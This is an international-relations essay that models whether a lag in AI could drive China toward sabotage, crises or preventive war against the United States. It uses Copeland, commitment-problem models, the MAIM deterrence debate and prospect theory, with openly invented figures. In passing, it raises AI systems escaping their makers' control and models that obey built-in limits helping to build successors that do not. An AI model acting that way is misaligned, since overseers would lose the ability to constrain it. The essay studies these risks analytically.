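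A permanent AI lag would also put Chinese leaders in the position that Copeland had in mind for the United States. In 2000 he saw the United States as the state that might decline and China as the rising one. As Wei reports, he thought the Americans could safely keep trading with China because they were far ahead in every kind of power, but that they might have to choose again within a decade or two. Their choice would then depend on how deep and inevitable they thought their decline was.

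### A worked example

Suppose the lagging state's leaders think a permanent AI lag is 90 per cent likely if they accept it, so q is 0.9. The figures in this example are invented. Because only survival matters in this theory, depth (d) here means the chance that the lag, if it came, would destroy the state. Let d be 0.5 to begin with.

- Acceptance gives a probability of survival of 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55.
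- Hard-line policy cuts the likelihood of the lag to 60 per cent, which would give 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.70. But the policy might cause an accidental war, so the state keeps only 0.88 of that. The result is about 0.62.
- War gives 0.40.

The leaders choose hard-line policy. The table shows what happens as their circumstances get worse.

| Situation | Acceptance | Hard-line policy | War | Best choice |
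|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lag would be fatal half the time | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.40 | Hard-line policy |
| The lag would be fatal 90 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Hard-line policy and war almost level |
| The same, but hard-line policy cuts the lag's likelihood only to 80 per cent | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.40 | War |
| The same again, but the war would be nuclear | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Hard-line policy |

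Whether war is the best choice depends on both how dangerous the lag is and how much hard-line policy can reduce its likelihood. If hard-line policy can cut that likelihood to 60 per cent, it is the best choice when d is between about 0.32 and 0.91. If it can cut the likelihood only to 80 per cent, the range narrows to between about 0.61 and 0.68. In both cases, the leaders accept the lag when d is below the range and go to war when d is above it.

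How certain the leaders are can also change the answer. Suppose q is only 0.27, because they doubt that the rival's lead would last. Even if the lag would be fatal 90 per cent of the time, acceptance gives 0.76. A hard-line policy that cut the lag's likelihood by a third, as in the table's first row, would give 0.74, so the leaders would do better to accept the lag than to risk an accidental war.

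With a 0.05 chance of surviving a nuclear war, war is worse than acceptance however large d is, because even if the lag would certainly be fatal, there is a 10 per cent chance that it never comes. Nuclear weapons also make accidents deadlier. The 0.88 might reflect a 20 per cent chance of an accidental war that the state would survive 40 per cent of the time. If that war were nuclear, the 0.88 would drop to 0.81, and hard-line policy would give a 0.23 chance of survival instead of 0.25, which is still slightly better than the 0.19 from acceptance.

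An obvious objection is that nobody can measure these probabilities in advance. AI makes this harder because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, governments can't count it as they count planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Historians can use leaders' private documents to find out what they expected, as Copeland does, but an analyst today can't read the Chinese leadership's files. Inferring the probabilities from what the leaders then do would be circular, as it would be for the reference point.

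The objection is decisive when hard-line policy and war are almost level, as in the second row, because a small error in either estimate reverses the prediction. An analyst shouldn't make a prediction in such cases. But in the last row, the leaders' estimate of their chance of surviving a nuclear war would have to rise fivefold before war matched hard-line policy, so an analyst can be fairly confident of that prediction without knowing any of the numbers precisely.

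Copeland's treatment of time is a separate problem. Patrick Shea, another contributor to McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, observes that in his later book Copeland never specifies how far ahead leaders look, and assumes that they value the future as much as the present. The rule of maximising survival over the "foreseeable future" is just as vague. Suppose the leaders in the first row halve the weight they give the lag because it is still years away, whereas an accidental war could happen this year. Then d is in effect 0.25, acceptance gives 0.78 and hard-line policy gives 0.75, so the leaders wait.

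### Whether anything short of war would help

China would still have to judge how much racing, sabotage or a crisis could do to prevent the lag. Racing would help most if China were held back by a lack of computing power, talent or stolen designs and could get more of them. It would help least if the United States had already automated its AI research and kept the results secret.

Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would hold back the American AI programme. Strikes on data centres would be more destructive, but the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. A crisis might persuade the Americans to limit their programme, but the lagging state would then have to trust them to keep to the limits.

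Copeland has since extended his theory to trade, arguing that leaders who fear losing access to vital markets and materials turn to hard-line policies. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* reports his warning that an all-out attempt to contain China economically, along with interference in its domestic politics, could push China towards a conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea. He recommends that the United States keep strong forces in East Asia while assuring China that trade will continue if it avoids aggression.

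Chip controls fit this argument well because they make a lag more likely and also stop China from catching up peacefully by buying or renting the restricted chips. In the example, controls might raise q and also weaken a policy, so that it could cut the lag's likelihood only to 80 per cent instead of 60. They would do less harm if China could soon make good chips of its own, or if they persuaded its leaders that a race was hopeless and that they could live with second place.

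Hard-line policy may also be more likely to cause an accidental war in an AI race than in earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. They add that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. After a covert cyberattack, a government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Chinese leaders would be slower to adopt hard-line policies if they understood these risks, but otherwise they might start a crisis that was more dangerous than they thought.

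### From acceptance to crisis

The theory predicts that Chinese leaders will tolerate the AI lag while they doubt that it will last or that it would threaten China's survival. As they become surer of it and expect it to do more damage, they will race harder. They will then turn to sabotage and crises, accepting a greater risk of accidental war. They will choose war only if they think the lag would probably be fatal, milder measures would do little to prevent it, and China would have a reasonable chance of surviving the war. Copeland's condition about polarity must also hold.

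Leaders of nuclear powers will rarely believe they have a reasonable chance of surviving a major war with each other. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it. But they also think either country might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The risk would be greatest if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

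The difference between risking a war and choosing one is central to Copeland's theory. Wikisum lists five ways a declining state may end up at war. It may attack directly, or use a crisis as a pretext for a war it already wants. It may also provoke a crisis to win concessions and fight if it doesn't get them. A state that would rather have peace may still fight because it expects an attack, or because its own provocations have made backing down look weak.

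For a nuclear-armed China, paths to war that begin with a crisis or a mistake are more plausible than a planned attack. Taiwan is the most likely setting, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. A Chinese blockade meant to force the United States to relax its chip controls, for example, could lead to a war that neither government intended.

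This prediction would change if Chinese leaders thought they could keep a strike limited. If a commander promised them that he could disable American data centres without provoking nuclear retaliation, that would imply a chance of survival far above 0.05. An analyst should therefore look for evidence of how Chinese leaders expect the United States to respond to a strike, as well as what they expect from AI.

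A planned nuclear war would count clearly against the theory if it began while racing still had a good chance of closing the gap. So would prolonged inaction by leaders who privately believed that the lag would probably destroy their state and that a fairly safe hard-line policy could prevent it.

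## What commitment-problem models predict

Commitment-problem models focus on what the leading state can offer the lagging state to avoid war. That offer hardly matters in Copeland's theory, in which the lagging state's leaders choose the safest of their own policies. In the models, both governments know each side's chance of winning a war and the damage it would cause. The leading state would willingly make concessions to avoid one, but nobody could force it to keep its promises later. The models show when it can't offer enough to prevent war.

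Fearon thought preventive motives were a more common cause of war than fear of imminent attack. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

### When the leading state can't offer enough

Suppose the two states share something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over East Asia. If they fought today, the lagging state would win with probability p, and the winner would keep the whole stake from then on. The lagging state's leaders think a permanent AI lag will begin next period with probability q. If it does, their chance of winning a war falls by d, so the expected fall is qd.

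The discount factor, δ, measures how much the two states care about the future. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today. War inflicts losses of c₁ on the lagging state and c₂ on the leading state, measured as shares of the stake's total discounted value over all periods. On that scale, the current period is worth 1 − δ and all later periods together are worth δ.

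The condition for war follows in four steps:

1. If the lagging state fights now, it can expect p − c₁.
2. If the leading state waits until next period and then fights, it can expect 1 − p + qd − c₂. It will never settle for less than that, whatever it promised earlier.
3. The leading state can therefore offer at most the whole of the current period's stake, plus whatever it won't be able to take by force later. Together these are worth (1 − δ) + δ(p − qd + c₂).
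4. The lagging state fights if p − c₁ is larger than this offer.

Rearranging gives the condition δqd > (1 − δ)(1 − p) + c₁ + δc₂. War follows when the lagging state's value for fighting now plus the leading state's discounted value for fighting next period exceeds the total to be divided. This condition adapts one from Powell, who uses a single figure for the destruction war causes and assumes the shift in power is certain.

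The right-hand side is the threshold that the expected shift has to exceed. Its first term reflects what the leading state can concede at once, while it is still weak. The rest is what the two sides would save by not fighting.

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and costs of 0.1 each, the bar is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.09, or 0.24. The table shows how certain the leaders would have to be before they fought. Depth can't exceed 0.5 here, because the chance of winning starts at 0.5 and can't fall below zero.

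| Cost of war to each side | Bar | Depth 0.2 | Depth 0.4 | Depth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.145 | War if q is above 0.81 | War if q is above 0.40 | War if q is above 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | Never | War if q is above 0.67 | War if q is above 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | Never | Never | Never |

Powell's version gives a test for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state's chance of winning has to fall by more than 0.25 to make war certain. If war would destroy half, the chance would have to fall by more than 1, which is impossible.

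Leaders' motive depends only on the product of q and d. Leaders who are certain of a lag of depth 0.3 have the same motive as leaders who see a 60 per cent chance of a lag of depth 0.5. Raising q from 90 to 100 per cent adds no more to the motive than raising it from 40 to 50.

In these models, a state fights because it expects to decline, so the motive also disappears once the shift is complete. The lagging state is then weaker, but it doesn't expect waiting to weaken it further, so it accepts the worse terms. If China accepted a lag, watched the American lead stop growing, and then attacked years later with no new decline in sight, the attack would be hard to explain as a commitment problem.

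### Who has the upper hand in the bargaining

War is certain when the condition holds and still possible when it fails, because the condition assumes that the leading state will later take no more than it could win by fighting. A leading state in a stronger bargaining position would take more. It could leave the lagging state with only what that state could expect from a war, and keep everything the two had saved by not fighting.

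In Fearon's version, one state makes demands and the other can only acquiesce or fight. If the leading state makes the demands, the bar becomes (1 − δ)(1 − p + c₁). With costs of 0.1 for each state, the bar falls from 0.24 to 0.06. A lag of depth 0.2, which could never make war certain in the table, now makes it certain once q exceeds one third.

Even costs of 0.3 no longer rule out war. The lagging state could expect 0.2 from fighting now, and would fight over a lag of depth 0.2 if q were above 0.44. A deeper lag wouldn't lower that threshold, because a lag of 0.2 already leaves the state with nothing from bargaining.

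Under either way of bargaining, no lag can make war rational if p − c₁ is 1 − δ or less, because the leading state can match that war payoff by handing over the whole of the current period's stake. In the example, this requires war to cost the lagging state at least 0.4. A nuclear war would easily cost that much. A war that both sides managed to keep conventional might not, and an analyst would then need to calculate the threshold for war under each way of bargaining. The two ways are extremes and neither is likely to be exactly right, but laboratory tests of commitment problems can show how people actually divide the gains from bargaining.

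This gives the leading state a way to reduce the danger before its lead arrives. If it could bind itself to share the benefits of peace later, for instance through an international body that it couldn't easily leave, it would raise the bar from 0.06 towards 0.24. It wouldn't have to promise to give up its advantage entirely.

### Slow shifts and strikes that buy time

Powell stresses large, rapid shifts in power, but Colin Krainin has argued that slow shifts can also cause war if they go on long enough. Much depends on how patient the declining state's leaders are. Suppose they are certain that their chance of winning will fall from 0.5 by 0.02 a year for 20 years, that the leading state will make the demands, and that war would lower their payoff by 0.1. If their annual discount factor, δ, is 0.9, the discounted fall in the first year is 0.018, which is below the threshold of 0.06 for going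 to war, so they wait. If δ is 0.98, the discounted fall is 0.0196 and the threshold is only 0.012, so they fight.

The fall in power is the same in both cases. Leaders who care about their country's position in 20 years have more reason to fight over a slow decline than leaders who think only about the next few years. The example leaves out the time that a slow decline gives governments to prepare, so it may overstate the danger from patient ones.

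In the model, war permanently solves the commitment problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, criticise the standard account for not specifying how fighting does this. Their objection is important for AI because a strike on data centres would leave the American government, army and engineers in place. The attacker would fall behind later, and the commitment problem would return as soon as the Americans rebuilt.

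If δ is 0.9 a year, delaying a permanent loss by three years reduces it by 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, and delaying it by six months reduces it by 5 per cent. If a lag of depth 0.4 is certain, the lagging state loses 0.36 of the stake, so a three-year delay is worth about 0.10 and a six-month delay about 0.02. A strike makes sense only if the lagging state would lose less from it, including from any retaliation, than the delay is worth. The delay would be worth much more if the lagging state could use it to catch up.

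### Pressures the condition leaves out

Powell describes a separate cause of war that doesn't depend on either state breaking a promise. A state may be able to deter its rival only by spending heavily on its armed forces forever, and it may prefer to fight one war that removes the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether Americans had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment.

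China could find itself in a similar position. Secure nuclear forces limit how much an AI lag could weaken China, but it would have to keep improving them for as long as American AI kept producing new threats to them. Still, if this took 3 per cent of China's resources every year, a war would have to be certain to remove the threat, and cost less than 3 per cent of everything China will ever have, to be cheaper than continuing to pay for deterrence as Eisenhower's successors did.

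Leaders may also want a war that their country doesn't need. For example, a ruling faction might get 80 per cent of the state's resources while it holds power and 20 per cent if it loses power. In peacetime it has an even chance of staying in power, but victory in war would raise that to 90 per cent. The country has an even chance of winning, and war destroys a tenth of the stake. A peaceful settlement that gave the country 45 per cent of the stake would be as good for it as war. But the faction would need the country to get 67 per cent to do as well from peace, and the rival state won't concede more than 55 per cent. The two states therefore can't reach a peaceful settlement, even though the balance of power between them isn't shifting.

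This model of Powell's, with invented figures, bears on whether the Chinese Communist Party's leaders could survive a settlement that conceded American superiority in AI. If they expected to lose power after a humiliating settlement, offers that looked generous to China might look worthless to them. But they would probably lose power after a lost war too, and a nuclear war would leave them little to govern.

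AI might add a reason to strike first. Fearon shows that when attacking first improves a state's odds of winning, each side needs a larger share in peacetime to prefer peace to attacking. If the odds are even and war would cost each side 0.1 of the value at stake, any split that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 will keep the peace. If attacking raised a state's chance of winning to 0.58 and being attacked lowered it to 0.42, only splits between 0.48 and 0.52 would keep the peace. AI-assisted cyberattacks that could disable an opponent's command systems would give the attacker this kind of advantage. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause war on their own, but thinks they make other disputes harder to settle.

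### Programmes that a rival chooses and may hide

The discussion so far has assumed that neither state controls the shift in power. But the most dangerous shifts often result from a state's decision to build something. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made this argument in a 2014 article, and Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces it to general readers. A rival's threat to attack may persuade a state not to build a weapon.

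Suppose a programme would create a lag of depth 0.4, with war costs of 0.1 for each state. If the lagging state can see everything, q is 1 when the leading state builds and 0 when it doesn't, so the lagging state would attack if it saw the programme begin. The leading state knows this and doesn't start the programme if it would rather give it up than fight. Peace holds in this case because the lagging state's certainty makes its threat of preventive war credible.

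Now suppose the lagging state can't see whether the leading state is building. The leading state is tempted to build in secret, so that its rival finds out too late to stop it, and the lagging state is tempted to strike on suspicion. In a simple version of this game, the leading state builds two-thirds of the time, which leaves the lagging state indifferent between striking and waiting. The lagging state strikes some of the time, and a third of its strikes hit a country that wasn't building.

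This gets worse when both sides lose less by fighting. If war lost each side only 0.05, the lagging state would be ready to strike at 40 per cent certainty, and six in ten of its strikes would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in general form and illustrate it with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that works on nuclear weapons over several years while a second state gets imperfect information about its efforts and progress. The second state is most tempted to attack when it thinks the programme is close to success. A change in its intelligence estimates can therefore cause a crisis even if the programme has not changed.

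A country would find it hard to show a rival how advanced its AI programme is. In Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War, the Japanese knew in 1904 that their army was better than Russian leaders supposed, and they might have won concessions if they could have proved it. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia to stop it. An American company that opened its laboratories to show that it was not close to superintelligence might similarly teach Chinese companies how to catch up.

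A state would also lose far more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up a bomb, because the same systems could bring growth and medical progress. A threat that would have stopped a weapons programme might therefore not stop an AI programme. Better information doesn't always make war less likely, either. Powell points out that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more confident about what sort of opponent they faced, which made them more willing to fight. If Chinese leaders became certain that nothing could persuade the United States to slow down, they would have one less reason to be patient.

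### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied this logic to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect great powers to treat a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone as a threat to their survival, and to stop it with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres and power supplies. They expect each country to know this and therefore not to race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

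IAPS breaks the argument into three premises and puts a rough probability on each:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China mounts attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. They are one analyst's judgements, but if the premises are plausible, there is a substantial risk of confrontation.

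The IAPS list of possible attacks runs from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear detonations high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the country. Near-total disempowerment is close to the largest depth the model allows, or 0.5 in the example. If a lag of that depth is certain, a six-month delay is worth about 0.02 of the stake. China might lose less than that from deniable sabotage, but would almost certainly lose more from a missile strike on American soil. The attacks most likely to win years of delay are also the ones most likely to start a nuclear war. So the models support only the claim that a lagging state will sabotage when it would lose little by doing so, which is weaker than MAIM.

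*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. IAPS, which collects arguments on both sides, mentions the reply that computing power is still very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. The reply on thresholds is that vague threats can deter too. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but the risk makes them more careful.

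The critics' point about intelligence seems to me the hardest for MAIM's supporters to answer, because poor visibility, as in the example of the hidden programme, weakens the threat against states that are building and directs some of the attacks at states that aren't. IAPS recognises this, and advises anyone who prefers MAIM to a race to build data centres far from other important sites and to stop short of the tightest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is going on. But a government worried about the theft of its models would want the tightest cybersecurity.

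MAIM also depends on AI advancing at the right speed. China may not notice in time if progress is too sudden, and the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking if it is too gradual. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, which would keep q low until late in the process.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the argument against Americans who want to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and other governments understand this, racing to build it gives them a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three exceptions: rivals might not grasp what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or rivals might think they could win the race. Secrecy is probably impossible for a project that large, and rivals would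 think they could win only if the race were so close that the United States might lose.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might attempt a limited attack if it thought it could contain the fighting. They don't claim that it would choose all-out war. In the model, Chinese leaders would be estimating a low c₁. That estimate could easily be wrong, since it depends on how the Americans would respond to something that has never happened.

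### Why the state in front may be the more dangerous one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are less alarmed. They use a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war to examine three scenarios in which rivalry over AGI might lead to one. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

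That result makes sense because a state that already has AGI also faces a decline when its rival catches up and ends its monopoly. The lagging state has more to fear, but the leading state has better odds in a war than the lagging state ever had, and AI may have reduced the losses it would suffer in fighting.

Suppose that the monopolist would win a war with probability 0.8, and that this would fall to 0.5 if its rival caught up. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.05 and its rival's by 0.1. By Powell's condition, the monopolist attacks if it is more than 59 per cent sure of losing its monopoly. Now suppose that a lagging state's chance of winning would fall by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.2, and that fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1. It would need to be 89 per cent sure of that decline to attack.

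The monopolist probably also has better evidence. It knows from experience that AGI is possible and what AGI can do, while a lagging state considering an attack before AGI is built has only forecasts. But the United States did not go to war to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons, even though Eisenhower's letter shows that its leaders later considered fighting before Soviet forces grew too large.

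A lagging state that shows restraint and lets its rival reach AGI first may later face an attack on its own programme as it tries to catch up. Leaders who expect this should include that risk when they judge how deep the lag will be. They also have a reason to abandon the attempt to catch up, or to hide it, and hiding it would bring back all the dangers of a secret programme.

The whole calculation depends on what leaders believe, which creates a problem for people who advise governments. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND work, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers fully how powerful AI may become or to say little and hope for stability. In the model, anything that convinces Chinese leaders that a deep American lead is likely raises qd. But uninformed leaders can't negotiate limits, and they may learn the truth at the worst time.

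### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

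Repetition doesn't help here, even though people who expect to meet again can usually punish each other for cheating. Fearon's discussion of the two gunslingers suggests this may be because a player whom the other can eliminate in one move never gets the chance to retaliate. A decisive lead in AI would also deny the weaker power that chance.

Root's last version adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that its makers can't control. These risks could make cooperation possible. Katzke and Futerman also count loss of control among the three dangers of a race, along with war between great powers and the concentration of power at home. They think the game was a trust dilemma all along, not a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too.

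The risk of losing control of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone is worth 4, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Each country will then race whatever the other does. But if the winner might lose control of its AI and end up with 0, racing alone is worth less than 3 once the chance of that passes 25 per cent. A country will then race only if it doesn't trust its rival to hold back.

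The two games differ partly in how dangerous superintelligence would be to the state that built it. A lagging state that believed this danger was serious would have a stronger case for bargaining, because the limits it asked for would also protect the leading state.

Trust would still require a way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman think verification could work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often identical and so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance through separate hardware or watermarks.

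Vaynman and Volpe's description fits the present industry better, because companies that aim for superintelligence sell their models to the public and use the same data centres to run them. But a cartel that labelled only military systems wouldn't solve the commitment problem if the feared shift in power came from general-purpose research.

### Making promises credible

Mueller, in the same volume, sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI programme into three familiar kinds, and each changes a different part of the calculation. Hardening or hiding data centres reduces what a strike could achieve. Threatening retaliation raises c₁, though the threat is weak against untraceable sabotage. Reassurance reduces the loss the rival expects if it waits.

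Patell and Guest examine in detail a strategy of reassurance, in which the United States would try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. One obstacle is that the United States would gain enormously from breaking such a promise. Another is that even an honest promise could fail, because intentions change. A new government might not honour its predecessor's word, and people who acquired unprecedented power might come to want things they hadn't wanted before.

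Several measures could support the promise, and each has its own weakness:

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | Breaking them would damage America's reputation | American voters might not mind, and a dominant country needs its reputation less |
| Spending money now or in instalments | The expense would show that the government means what it says | A government with aggressive plans would pay as well, because it gains even more from avoiding a preventive war |
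| Assets in escrow | The United States would forfeit them if it broke its word | They would have to be worth more than the gains from dominance |
| AI that can't or won't help to attack other countries' sovereignty | Dominance through AI would become difficult or impossible | Rivals couldn't easily confirm that every system complied, or that no secret system existed |

The prediction in the spending row differs from what governments are used to. When a state mobilises troops, the expense helps show that it is serious, because a bluffing state would be less willing to pay. Here an aggressive United States has a stronger reason to pay than one that is not aggressive, so China learns little from the spending.

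Limits built into AI systems come closest to a solution, but they also have technical problems. Developers can't yet reliably make models refuse particular requests. A model that obeyed the limits might still help build a successor that didn't, or contribute to ordinary research that produced a weapon. Patell and Guest suggest combining many imperfect measures, including diplomacy and clauses about sovereignty in the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave.

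IAPS finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. That may be true if Chinese leaders are certain of the worst, but the condition for war shows that even quite unreliable promises could matter. With war costs of 0.1 each, as before, a q of 0.8 and a d of 0.4, China's expected loss is 0.32, and war is certain only above about 0.27. If Chinese leaders thought there was even a one-in-six chance that American promises would hold and spare them the loss, their expected loss would fall to about 0.27.

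The example uses the higher of the two thresholds. If the leading state could dictate terms later, the product would have to fall below 0.07, and China would need to be about 80 per cent confident in the promises. Reassurance therefore helps most when the expected loss is near the point where war makes sense, and can do little for a government that expects both total defeat and merciless terms.

How long a promise has to last also matters. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up within ten years need reassurance only for those ten years. And even if the United States could overthrow the Chinese government, it might prefer trade and growth to the expense and risk of trying. IAPS distinguishes between being able to defeat any rival and being able to do so at negligible cost.

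A government that wanted to reassure China would have to consider what its companies say. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military writers treating the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials may give that statement more weight than a pledge from the State Department.

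## What loss-aversion accounts predict

Copeland's theory and the commitment-problem models assume that leaders care only about where their state ends up and weigh each outcome by its probability. Loss-aversion accounts drop both assumptions. They draw on experiments where people compared outcomes with a reference point and treated a certain loss as much worse than a very likely one.

Most of these accounts use prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. It divides a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, people settle on a reference point and identify their options, the possible outcomes of each, and how likely each outcome is. In the evaluation phase, they value the outcomes as gains or losses relative to the reference point, weight them by distorted probabilities, and choose the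 option with the highest total.

### Values and weights

The value function describes how good or bad an outcome feels. It is steeper for losses than for gains (loss aversion) and flattens with distance from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity). Going from a loss of $900 to a loss of $1,000 therefore feels like a smaller change than going from no loss to a loss of $100. The weighting function turns probabilities into weights, which are higher than the probabilities themselves when those are small and lower when they are large.

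Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave both functions exact forms:

- A gain of x has the value x^0.88.
- A loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The 2.25 is λ, the strength of loss aversion.
- A gain with probability p has the weight p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).
- A loss with probability p has a weight, w(p), given by the same formula with 0.69 in place of 0.61.

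These numbers are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble next to a series of sure amounts, and used the student's choices to estimate the sure amount that the student considered equal to the gamble. The students received a flat fee, though Tversky and Kahneman report that paying people according to their choices makes little difference.

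When a loss was at least 50 per cent likely, the students favoured gambling 87 per cent of the time. The median student thought a 90 per cent chance of losing $200 was no worse than a certain loss of $155, although the average loss from the gamble is $180. When a loss had a probability of 10 per cent or less, the students chose cautiously 80 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent chance of losing $400 seemed as bad to the median student as a certain loss of $14, although the average loss is only $4. The pattern reversed for gains, with the students playing safe when a gain was likely and gambling when it was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

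The 1992 version also changed how the theory handles gambles with several outcomes. The original weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that people would choose a plainly worse option. The later version ranks the losses from the worst upwards. The worst loss gets the weight of its own probability, and the next worst gets the weight of their combined probability minus the weight already given to the worst. The change matters for a strike that could fail in several ways, including nuclear war, but not for one that can fail in only one way.

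### Why loss aversion alone discourages gambling

Loss aversion makes people less willing to take a gamble that could end in either a gain or a loss. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they stood to win about $202. The theory's formulas, with the median parameter values, give $274, so they overstate this reluctance. A state that was content with its position and considered attacking a neighbour to improve it would be more cautious than a comparison of average outcomes suggests.

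When every outcome is either a loss or no change, the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so leaders with a λ of 5 make the same choice as leaders with a λ of 1. Any extra willingness to gamble has to come from diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting.

Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, separate these effects with a choice between losing $900 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the gamble. One reason is that losing $1,000 feels only slightly worse than losing $900. The other, which Kahneman and Renshon think is probably more important, is that people give a sure loss its full weight but discount a likely one. In Russian roulette, most people feel they should pay more to remove the only bullet than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, although both reduce the chance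 of dying by the same amount.

With the median values, people would still gamble if the possible loss were $1,200 instead of $1,000. Accounts that predict risk-taking by declining states would make the same prediction if losses felt no worse than gains, so "loss aversion" is a loose name for them.

### Leaders who are slow to accept a loss

In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), Levy suggested that, under prospect theory, leaders take more risks to keep what their state has than to add to it. After losing territory, reputation or support at home, they tend to take excessive risks to recover it instead of adjusting to the loss. They adjust quickly to gains, and then take excessive risks to keep them.

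Experiments on ownership suggest that renormalisation is fast after a gain and slow after a loss. In one that Kahneman and Renshon describe, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.50. The owners had treated the mug as theirs within minutes. People who lose something seem to keep comparing their position with the one they had before the loss.

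Kahneman and Renshon describe a war in which one country takes valuable territory from another. The winner soon regards the territory as its own, while the loser still regards it as stolen. Each then faces a loss if the other gets its way, which inclines both to take risks. Something similar could happen with AI chips. American officials may already consider their lead part of the normal order, so relaxing the November rules could feel like a loss in Washington. Keeping the rules could also feel like a loss in Beijing, where ministries responded to them by defending access that Chinese firms had just lost.

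On Levy's account, Chinese leaders might still be tempted to gamble after falling permanently behind in AI, as long as they had not accepted it. He can't say how long acceptance would take, because he found little research on how quickly people adjust or what makes them adjust.

Kahneman and Renshon note, however, that people don't feel a loss when they give up things they hold in order to trade, and that a government may feel the same about territory it holds to bargain with. If Beijing restricted mineral exports mainly to get better terms on chips, it should find the restrictions easy to lift.

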